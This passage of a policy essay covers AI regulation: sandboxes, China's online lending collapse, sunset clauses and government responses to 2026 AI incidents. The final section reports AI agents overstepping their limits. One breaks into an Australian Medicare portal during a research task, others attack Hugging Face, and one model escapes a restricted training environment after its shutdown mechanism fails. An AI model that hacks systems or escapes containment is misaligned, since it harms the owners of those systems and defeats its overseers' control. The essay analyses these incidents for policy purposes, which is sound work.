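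The Act also lets companies test high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox, with less involvement from the authorities. Ruschemeier wonders whether this will reduce participation in the sandboxes, and cites research arguing that such tests do little for regulatory learning because companies use them as a last step before a launch. She wants to keep the largest technology companies out of the sandboxes, so that public money helps smaller competitors. That is reasonable as competition policy, but the largest companies build most of the leading models, so regulators would have to learn about those models elsewhere.

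#### General-purpose models already in use

Financial regulators have gone further than the EU in testing products built on general-purpose models. The FCA's "Supercharged Sandbox" gives firms extra data and computing power to develop AI tools. It received 132 applications in 2025 and accepted 17% of them. Anthropic now supports the programme, as Financial Planning Today's *FCA signs deal with Anthropic to boost Sandbox AI support* reports. In a separate scheme, Barclays, Experian, Lloyds and UBS are among the companies testing AI applications in live markets. The FCA promised to report on good and poor practice later in 2026, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026).

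Trials like these can show how a model behaves in one setting. A bank can find out whether its staff catch the model's mistakes, whether customers understand that they are talking to a machine, and whether its records would let an inspector reconstruct a bad decision. Officials can also see whether a rule can be followed. The model's developer often cannot know these things in advance, because they depend on the bank as much as on the model.

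A small trial provides much less evidence about the model itself. Suppose 2,000 customers use a product and none comes to serious harm. By the calculation used earlier for drone flights, this is still consistent with serious harm to about one customer in 670. At that rate, a model with 100 million users would seriously harm about 150,000 of them. Some dangers would not appear in a customer trial. Testing a mortgage adviser, for example, won't reveal that the model behind it can break into computer networks, because finding that ability takes specialists who deliberately look for it.

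A sandbox's main safeguard, the limit on how many people a trial can affect, is also missing when an AI model is already in wide use. The FCA can limit a new payment service to a few hundred customers, but restricting a bank's trial of a model would not limit its use by millions of people elsewhere. The draft EU rules on sandboxes admit only systems that are not yet on the market. A new product built on an existing model could still qualify, but the test would cover only the new product.

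Results can also go out of date quickly. If the developer replaces the model halfway through a six-month test, the results from the first three months describe a product that no longer exists. In April 2026 Korea's FSC simplified approval for sandbox firms that change the generative AI model behind their service, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated* (2026). This keeps products up to date, but officials need another way to find out whether the new model has faults that the old one lacked.

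### China's online lending boom

In peer-to-peer lending, a website matches savers with people or small businesses that want to borrow. The first Chinese platform, PPDai, opened in 2007. For years, anyone could start a platform with an ordinary business registration. They needed no banking licence and no more minimum capital than any other company. Many borrowers had little chance of getting a bank loan, and investors earned far more than banks paid on deposits. Many platforms promised to cover losses, so people treated their investments as savings accounts.

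The figures for outstanding loans in this table come from Wangdaizhijia, a Chinese website that tracked the industry.

| End of year | Loans outstanding (billion yuan) | What the authorities had done |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 27 | Warned banks about the risks of online lending (2011) |
| 2014 | 104 | Issued no binding rules for platforms |
| 2015 | 439 | Issued joint guidelines (July); closed Ezubao (December) |
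| 2016 | 816 | Issued binding rules (August), with a year to comply |
| 2017 | 1,225 | Let the first deadline pass and set a new one for mid-2018 |
| 2018 | 789 | Begun closing platforms after a wave of failures |

Ezubao, the most notorious platform, opened in July 2014, advertised on state television and offered returns of up to about 15% a year. A former executive told Xinhua that 95% of its projects were fake. The company paid earlier investors with money from later ones until the police closed it in December 2015. A Beijing court later found that it had taken 59.8 billion yuan from about 1.15 million people, excluding reinvested money, and had left 38 billion yuan unpaid. The court sentenced its founder to life in prison.

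The rules of August 2016 were strict. A platform could only introduce lenders to borrowers. It could not pool their money, lend its own or guarantee returns, and it had to keep customers' funds in a bank. An individual could borrow at most 200,000 yuan through one platform. Platforms also had to register with local authorities, which many could not do without giving up their existing business. In December 2017 officials extended the registration deadline to June 2018, but they never completed the registration process.

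Hundreds of platforms failed in the summer of 2018, as worried investors tried to withdraw their money and borrowers stopped repaying lenders they expected to disappear. Officials then gave up on making the industry safe and pushed platforms to close or become small-loan companies. In November 2020, a senior lawyer at the banking regulator announced that no platforms were left, down from about 5,000 at the peak. In August 2020, the head of the regulator had said that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, about $115 billion. That figure is an upper estimate of investors' losses at the platforms it covers, because they may have recovered some of the money since.

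#### What did most of the damage

Slow revision is the obvious explanation. The banking regulator had noticed the danger by August 2011 but issued binding rules only five years later. At the end of 2013, closing every platform would have meant unwinding 27 billion yuan of loans. Four years later, outstanding loans were 45 times that amount.

But the timing of the losses doesn't fit this explanation very well. The average loan lasted less than a year, so when the platforms failed in mid-2018, most of the money in them had been lent after the strict rules came into force. Investors were often rolling over older savings, so the delay before 2016 still mattered. Even so, outstanding loans grew by half in 2017, when every platform was supposed to be complying or winding down. A better rule in 2014 might have changed little if enforcement had been the same.

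Weak enforcement best explains the Ezubao case. Chinese criminal law already prohibited fraudulent fundraising and taking deposits from the public without permission, so authorities could have stopped the company without revising the law, but it operated for 17 months. However, the amount it left unpaid was less than 5% of the 800 billion yuan that investors across the industry were still owed in 2020. Most of the damage came from less brazen platforms, including some that began honestly and then used new money to cover bad loans.

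Lenient entry seems to have done the most damage, because it made good enforcement difficult later. By mid-2016, more than 4,000 platforms had opened in China, and the banking regulator counted over 40% of them as failed or in trouble. Local finance offices with few staff had to examine the rest. If officials had applied the rules at once, many platforms would have collapsed and investors would have blamed the government, so officials had a reason to postpone enforcement each time a deadline approached. Meanwhile, the sums at risk kept growing. With a licensing requirement from the start, officials would have had far fewer platforms to supervise and could have turned away those that depended on guarantees they could not honour.

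Britain is a rough comparison. The FCA has required peer-to-peer platforms to seek authorisation since April 2014, when the industry was still small. Lendy, a property lender, still collapsed in May 2019, less than a year after the FCA had fully authorised it, with about £160 million of loans outstanding. But the regulator was dealing with dozens of firms, and it could tighten the rules without bringing down the whole industry. In December 2019 it barred new, inexperienced investors from putting more than 10% of their investable assets into such loans. Britain's market was much smaller than China's and its investors had other choices, so licensing cannot explain all of the difference from China.

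Rinehart's argument for waiting depends on how much harm a late law can still prevent. In China that amount shrank every year, because each new platform and investor made a strict rule more painful to apply. When officials did act, they closed platforms that had followed the rules along with the fraudulent ones, and small borrowers lost a source of credit that some had used well.

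## Sunset clauses: does a fixed expiry date make lawmakers revise?

The FAA missed two deadlines for its new drone rule, and Chinese officials let two deadlines for registering online lenders pass. In both cases the old arrangements continued. A sunset clause gives a deadline a consequence, because the law or agency expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

Most laws stay in force until somebody gathers the votes to repeal them, but a law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters gather the votes to keep it. A deadlock therefore ends the law. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, give reasons both sides might accept such a clause. Opponents get a second chance to fight the law, with evidence of how it has worked. Supporters expect that a smooth trial and the people who have come to depend on the law will help them renew it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary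 Legislation*, argues that temporary laws should be the rule in some areas of policy.

A sunset clause forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a law, but they can renew it by changing only the expiry date. In the ageing model, such a renewal would not count as a reset, because it would not add to the rule's safety margin.

### What expires, and what only needs a review

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Example |
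|---|---|---|
| Sunset on a law | The law ends | The US cybersecurity information-sharing law of 2015 |
| Sunset on an agency | The agency closes | State agencies in Texas |
| Sunset on individual regulations | The regulation ends, but the agency and its statute remain | Tennessee, where new agency rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them |
| Duty to review | The rule stays as it was | The scheduled reviews in the EU AI Act |

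In a Texas sunset review, the agency first evaluates itself. The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission then analyse its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings, according to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). The process takes a lot of work. Underhill and Ayres cite a count of 36 states that adopted agency reviews between 1976 and 1982, and a 1990 survey that found 12 states had given them up. The reasons included cost, heavy lobbying and disappointment that so few agencies closed.

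A legislature can also make expiry conditional, so that a law ends unless an evaluation finds that it worked. If a good result keeps the law in force automatically, a deadlock cannot end an effective law, as it could if the legislature still had to vote. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, proposes a version for costly federal regulations, in which later reviews would check the original cost and benefit estimates.

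Conditional expiry suits a health programme better than a rule against rare disasters. If a certain kind of AI disaster had a 2% chance of happening each year, five years would pass without one about 90% of the time even if the law did nothing. Five years without a disaster therefore wouldn't show that the law had worked, or that it was unnecessary.

### What researchers have measured

Supporters often describe temporary laws as experiments that a legislature can evaluate and then keep, change or drop. In *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2018) checked whether the Knesset, Israel's parliament, used them this way. His summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, describes a large gap between theory and practice, with findings that challenge the supposed link between temporary laws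 and experiment or better regulation. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of the laws passed by the first Knesset to 15.41% in the 19th. Most of them expired, contrary to the common belief that legislators always renew them. Sunset clauses can therefore end laws, but a law written for a passing need may expire without anyone judging whether it worked.

Kotler Hadari (2020) shows in *The political turmoil* how renewal can become a habit. For five years, Israel's public security minister kept extending a temporary rule that let security guards take their work firearms home. Campaigners complained that nobody had collected data on its effects. Bar-Siman-Tov told her that members of the Knesset sometimes first saw the figures for a law on the morning of the debate about extending it.

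The boldest claim for sunset clauses is about economic growth. In *An iridescent sunset* (2025), Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt studied US states from 1963 to 2022, distinguishing sunsets on agencies, sunsets on rules, and resets led by a governor. They compared the change in states that adopted a sunset law with the change over the same years in states that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adoption was associated with a rise in real GDP per person of about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years.

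The estimate is hard to believe as an effect of reviewing state agencies, because an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year would have to grow by about 4.5% a year for a decade. Quandt acknowledges that the estimate becomes meaningfully smaller without the states that lacked a good match, and that some groups of adopters show negative effects. Good comparisons must be scarce, since so many states adopted sunset laws within a few years.

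For rules, the economists used synthetic controls, which compare a state with a weighted mix of others that resembled it before the change. Tennessee gained about $3,000 in GDP per person after adopting its sunset law in 1991, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's reset was too recent to judge. Quandt is the Cicero Institute's chief economist, and both institutes that promote the study favour deregulation. Even if the gains are real, higher GDP does not show that the surviving rules protected people better, and neither does a smaller budget or a shorter rule book. Sobel and Dove's *State Regulatory Review*, for example, studied how review procedures in the 50 states affected the amount of regulation, not its quality.

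One of Quandt's interpretations may apply to AI anyway. He thinks agency sunsets produce most of their gains in the early reviews, which clear out a backlog of low-value programmes. After that, agencies learn how to survive a review and the process becomes routine.

#### Winning votes for a law

There is better evidence that a sunset clause helps a bill pass. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) examined 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 13% of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the others. But sponsors may add a sunset because a bill is in trouble, and some temporary bills, such as government funding bills, pass because Congress needs them.

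To separate the effect of a sunset from sponsors' reasons for including one, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children a bill's sponsor had. This number predicted whether the sponsor would include a sunset, and they assumed that it didn't otherwise affect the bill's chances of passing. On that assumption, a sunset raised the probability of passage by about 60%. The assumption is questionable because older legislators may have more children and also more influence.

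Underhill and Ayres tested how sunset clauses affect public opinion. In 2019 they asked 1,639 American adults to read about one proposed law on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They randomly varied whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and whether it had no sunset, a five-year sunset or a five-year sunset that depended on an evaluation. Sunsets did not significantly change support overall. They raised support for conservative laws, mainly among liberals, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal laws.

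The participants were online volunteers, not legislators, and the experiment was too small to give firm results for each political group. Still, participants thought Congress was less likely to keep an ineffective law if it had a sunset clause. This expectation could help a government pass a stricter AI law than it could pass permanently, so a sunset clause could increase strictness even if nobody ever revised the law.

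Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, object to using sunsets merely to overcome opposition. Some Knesset members said they would vote for a temporary law they would have opposed as a permanent one. If renewal is then a formality, the legislature ends up with a law it would not have chosen.

### Drug-review fees: a sunset that leads to revision

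Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees that help fund its reviews of new drugs. The agency's authority to collect them expires about every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate the fees and performance goals, such as how quickly the agency should complete a review (Holland & Knight, 2026). Congress then has to pass the result.

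The current authority ends in September 2027. The first public meeting about the next renewal took place on 14 July 2025, more than 26 months earlier, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. Orelli's *BIO 2026* (2026) reports that industry representatives counted 127 negotiating sessions. The FDA published the draft terms for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and invited comments until October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

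Besides changing the date, the negotiators added two meetings to the draft about manufacturing problems, a leading cause of delayed approvals. One takes place before a company applies and the other after the FDA inspects a factory. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) credits the fee system with cutting review times from an average of more than 29 months in 1992 to a median of 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business lobby, and faster reviews are not necessarily better. Much of the improvement may also come from the money the fees bring in, which a permanent law could have collected too.

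Each renewal also gives the industry a chance to bargain. The negotiators had considered a $10 million penalty for companies that run a drug's first human tests outside the United States. By April 2026, a $2 million fee reduction for testing in the United States had replaced it, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The FDA (2026) recorded that consumer groups saw the proposed agreement at a meeting that month and raised concerns about public health and transparency.

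The rule that a company needs approval to sell a new drug does not expire with the fees. If Congress missed the date, the FDA would lose money and companies would probably wait longer for decisions, but nobody could start selling untested medicines.

### The cybersecurity law that lapsed twice

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years.

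| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expires as the government shuts down |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second lapse of a few days, Congress revives it until 30 September |
| September 2026 | Congress extends it until 11 December |

All three extensions were part of bills to fund the government, so the law's survival depended on budget disputes unrelated to cybersecurity. A long renewal has support in both parties, and the Trump administration asked for ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Touts 10-Year Extension of Cybersecurity Law* (2026). But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked one. The expiry date gave him a way to bargain over a different subject. He first wants a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict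 speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

In November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of an information-sharing law in the annual defence bill. The House version contained a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

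The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI. The Government Accountability Office reported in November that this makes AI-specific threats difficult to report, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* confirms that the February renewal nonetheless left the act's substance unchanged. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the dispute had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. He wants a medium-term renewal of the existing text so that Congress has time to update it.

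The lapses seem to have done less damage than many people feared. Companies kept sharing information during the first lapse, although they had to reassess their legal risks, according to the Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). Daniel saw little change among existing participants but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new ones. Congress made the February renewal retroactive to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

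An agency and the industry start work on the drug-fee law two years before it expires and bring Congress a finished agreement. Nobody had an equivalent duty to prepare a new version of the cybersecurity law. That law had broad support but was not renewed on time, because one well-placed opponent could wait for the deadline.

### Two years or five for an AI law

A shorter term gives lawmakers more chances to update an AI law, but it also raises the risk that they let it lapse. The table below uses METR's doubling time of 4.3 months and a rule with a safety margin of 8. It assumes that every renewal brings the rule fully up to date. The last row also assumes that each renewal has a 10% chance of missing its deadline.

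| | Two-year sunset | Five-year sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of AI task length between renewals | 5.6 | 14 |
| Share of time the rule is inadequate, without lapses | 46% | 78% |
| Renewals in ten years | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one lapse in ten years | 41% | 19% |

Even the two-year rule falls short nearly half the time, so an agency would need some way to change the details between renewals. Assuming that every renewal updates the rule is also generous. If lawmakers revise the law at only two of the five renewals and just extend the expiry date at the others, a two-year sunset produces as many revisions as a five-year sunset that leads to a revision every time. The law would still face five expiry deadlines instead of two.

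A renewal process as long as the FDA's would not fit into a two-year term, because officials would have to start on the next version before the current one took effect. Under that pressure, they would probably copy the old text. A five-year term leaves time for a serious evaluation, but the evidence could come from AI systems that hardly anyone still uses.

Bar-Siman-Tov proposes to counter routine renewal by pairing every extension clause with an evaluation clause that specifies which data officials must collect and when they must report to the legislature. For an AI law, the report could cover incidents, compliance costs and capabilities the drafters did not foresee. Lawmakers could still ignore the report, but they would find it harder to renew the law without knowing what had changed.

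A lapse would do more harm to some AI rules than to others. Fagan (2013), in *After the sunset*, argues that a temporary law can keep shaping how organisations behave after it expires. This fits the cybersecurity case, in which companies already had the habit and the systems for sharing. An AI developer might keep reporting incidents for a few weeks after a lapse, but it would have less reason to keep observing a costly ban on releasing a dangerous model, especially if its rivals were about to release theirs. Congress could retroactively restore legal protection for the weeks companies had missed, but it could not recall a model published during a three-day gap.

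### Restrictions, exemptions or both

If lawmakers deadlock, a restriction with a sunset clause expires and people lose its protection. Putting the sunset on an exemption avoids this, because the restriction applies again when the exemption expires. For instance, a government with a strict AI law could let hospitals use a diagnostic system for two years without the usual assessment. If the hospitals wanted to continue, they and the developer would have to show what had happened in that time. It makes sense for them to bear this burden because they hold most of the evidence.

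Expiring exemptions can interrupt services. South Korea had to allow extensions in its financial sandbox so that services would not stop before the law changed. An expiry date also doesn't make every exemption safe. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that a law ordering amputation for theft would do permanent injury even if it lasted only two months. A temporary exemption for publishing a dangerous model's files would also do permanent harm.

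Sunset clauses make the most sense for rules that are likely to become too strict and whose lapse would do little lasting damage, such as a paperwork duty for models above a fixed compute threshold. For rules against severe and irreversible harm, a permanent restriction with a required review is safer, although lawmakers will feel less pressure to act on the review.

Lawmakers could also let a restriction and a benefit expire together. Suppose an AI law required developers to test their models and gave those that passed some protection from lawsuits. A developer that disliked the tests would lose its protection if it blocked renewal, much as drug companies would lose quick reviews. A senator could still block renewal over an unrelated demand, and the public would lose the testing rule in a deadlock. The drug-fee law avoids that danger by keeping the approval requirement permanent.

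### The objection from legal certainty

People and companies need to know what the law will be before they make long commitments. Underhill and Ayres cite research showing that expiring tax credits for renewable energy deterred the long-term investments they were supposed to encourage. The cybersecurity law caused a similar problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) advised companies to look for other legal grounds for sharing information, because they could not be sure the act would last.

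Fernandes da Silva Ranchordas (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that legal certainty does not require laws to stay the same forever. She says some gradual or temporary uncertainty may be necessary for the law to keep reflecting society and so provide enough certainty in the long run. A permanent AI rule that no longer fits the technology is not very predictable either, since companies have to guess how officials will apply it and when the legislature will replace it.

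Her reply is more convincing when the decision comes well before the expiry date. Drug companies could read the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 more than a year before those terms were due to begin. By contrast, companies that share cyber threat information had less than a week of guaranteed protection left in early December 2026.

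## How governments responded to the AI advances and incidents of 2026

Congress knew ten years in advance when its cybersecurity law would expire, but governments had no such notice of the AI events of 2026. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health portal, OpenAI twice paused part of its work, and models at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in encryption. The speed of each response depended on when officials found out, what the law allowed, and how soon they decided to act.

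### What the faster fall in pretraining loss implies

These events happened during an apparent acceleration in AI progress. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and take the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do this for every token (a word or part of a word) and average the results, so a lower figure means better prediction.

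Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. By their figures, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before then and about 17% a year afterward.

This does not mean that capabilities are growing seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced most of the gains of the preceding years. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A regulator that used loss to decide when to revise its rules would have seen little reason to act between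 2023 and late 2025.

The sharp bend in the curve may also be partly an artefact. Toby Ord suspects so, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any shared limit.

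If the acceleration is real, its effect on regulation depends on whether it is a one-time catch-up or a lasting change, and nine months of data are not enough to tell. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In the ageing model, a catch-up like this is a single jump in capability, while a lasting acceleration would shorten the doubling time for every later rule.

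In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) predicts further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Even a fast legislature cannot write a specific rule for an ability that the developer cannot name, but it can require developers to test for new abilities and report what they find. OpenAI published its loss figures voluntarily, nine months after the break in the trend.

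### Jumps in capability and failures of control

| Event | When it happened | When an authority learned | First response | Binding on the developer? | Rules changed by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a Medicare portal | 19 June | 11 September | The Australian agency investigated and secured its system | No | None; Australia plans a law for 2027 |
| Signs of critical hacking ability in OpenAI's Astra model | Announced 7 August | 7 August at the latest | OpenAI paused some work | Only under its own policy | OpenAI's safeguards |
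| A model's escape from a restricted training environment | 20 September | By late September | OpenAI paused training of its strongest models | No | OpenAI's safeguards |
| Weaknesses in encryption | Date of discovery not public | Some weeks before December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked for a pause in research | Unclear | None; the NSA is considering restrictions |

Astra and the encryption findings are the most likely capability jumps, because in both cases new models could apparently do something earlier ones could not. But OpenAI had foreseen that models might gain critical hacking ability and had written a threshold for it. The Medicare breach revealed an ability that OpenAI's agents already had in June, though the company had not noticed it. The September escape mainly exposed a flaw in containment, although a stronger model may have been better at finding it.

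### The Medicare breach

The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

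OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, and used an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email arrived.

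The breach therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and the Australian government did not know about it for the first 83. OpenAI had not recorded the breach for 54 days, then took another 29 to tell Australia. Officials took the remaining nine to read the email, check it and pass the news on.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed in a speech at the United Nations that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems and that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice. The government then set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.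 Information Age reports that the affair strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Services Australia already had the legal power to secure its own portal and began doing so within days of reading the email. Acting against OpenAI was harder because Australia's criminal law on unauthorised computer access mostly depends on what a person intended, which is difficult to establish when an AI agent chose the method itself.

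Other governments had reporting rules, but none would clearly have required OpenAI to report a similar breach on their territory. In the EU, the code of practice that OpenAI signed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. But the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and this was an internal agent. The Commission also could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, but covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

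China's generative AI measures exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public. Its cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but that duty would fall most clearly on the organisation attacked. In this case that was Services Australia, which did not know about the attack.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the company found out much sooner than Services Australia had. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible, including one it had not released. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for an evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

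On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it says took no part in that attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, as were many projects involving Astra or hacking research, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

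OpenAI could act quickly in August because it had already made the main decision. Its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical threshold, Fortune (2026) reports. But OpenAI also judged whether Astra had reached that threshold, chose which work to stop, and could have changed the policy.

Governments had little power to order such a pause, and this was a bigger obstacle than slow decisions. No federal statute lets American officials stop a company from training a dangerous model. The European Commission had gained its enforcement powers five days before the announcement, but they mainly concern models on the EU market. Its first formal requests for information went to developers generally, 17 days after the announcement. Chinese officials can require a security assessment before a company launches a model to the public, but that would not have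 stopped OpenAI from training one in the United States.

#### The September escape

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

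OpenAI then changed its safeguards within two months. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further changes. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

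No government changed a binding rule on containment in that time. But emergency powers might not have helped on the day of the escape, because any order to shut the model down would have depended on OpenAI's faulty shutdown mechanism. A legal power to stop a model is useful only if the developer has built and tested a way to stop it.

#### California goes to court

The strongest public action against OpenAI relied on old law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. He argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance and asks a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any resulting profits, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state also alleges unfair and unlawful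 business practices.

Much of the dispute is about what OpenAI has disclosed. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He also alleges that the company answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

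OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, supports its point about other developers by describing security incidents involving Anthropic's and Meta's systems. But incidents at other developers do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI withheld information from investigators.

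The suit shows that a government can act without waiting for an AI statute, but litigation is still slow. The court has not ordered OpenAI to change anything, and the company had already rewritten many of its safeguards before Bonta sued.

### The encryption weaknesses

The companies told officials privately about the encryption weaknesses before the public learned of them. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA made the request weeks before the New York Times reported it on 3 December.

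On 2 December the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster transition, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

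OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that unreleased models had found the cryptographic weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods and plan to switch their own systems to new encryption by mid-2027. Their joint statement did not announce a pause in research.

#### A request or an order?

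Reports differ on how much choice the companies had. Faisal describes a request, while Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, describes an instruction. Wheatley also says the agency is considering tighter restrictions. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown and proposed rules for future work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

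The NSA has no general legal power to stop private mathematical research. The government can order inventors to keep patent applications secret. It did so in 1978 for a Wisconsin computer scientist's encryption device, but withdrew the order within months after protests. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which can change its export controls within days, could have used them to restrict the transfer of unpublished encryption technology to foreigners. Those controls would have limited who received the findings, but would not necessarily have stopped the research.

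The EU had even fewer legal tools, because its AI Act doesn't cover research on models before they reach the market. China has more direct rules, which since 2021 have required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days and have restricted the sharing of unpublished flaws with foreigners. It is unclear whether these rules cover a mathematical weakness that an AI developer finds in a method used by thousands of products.

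An informal request was probably the fastest way to keep the methods from spreading. Once someone publishes an attack, no government can withdraw it, so there is a strong case for acting before a formal rule exists. But a request to two American companies doesn't bind developers abroad, and outsiders can't check its terms or know when it ends.

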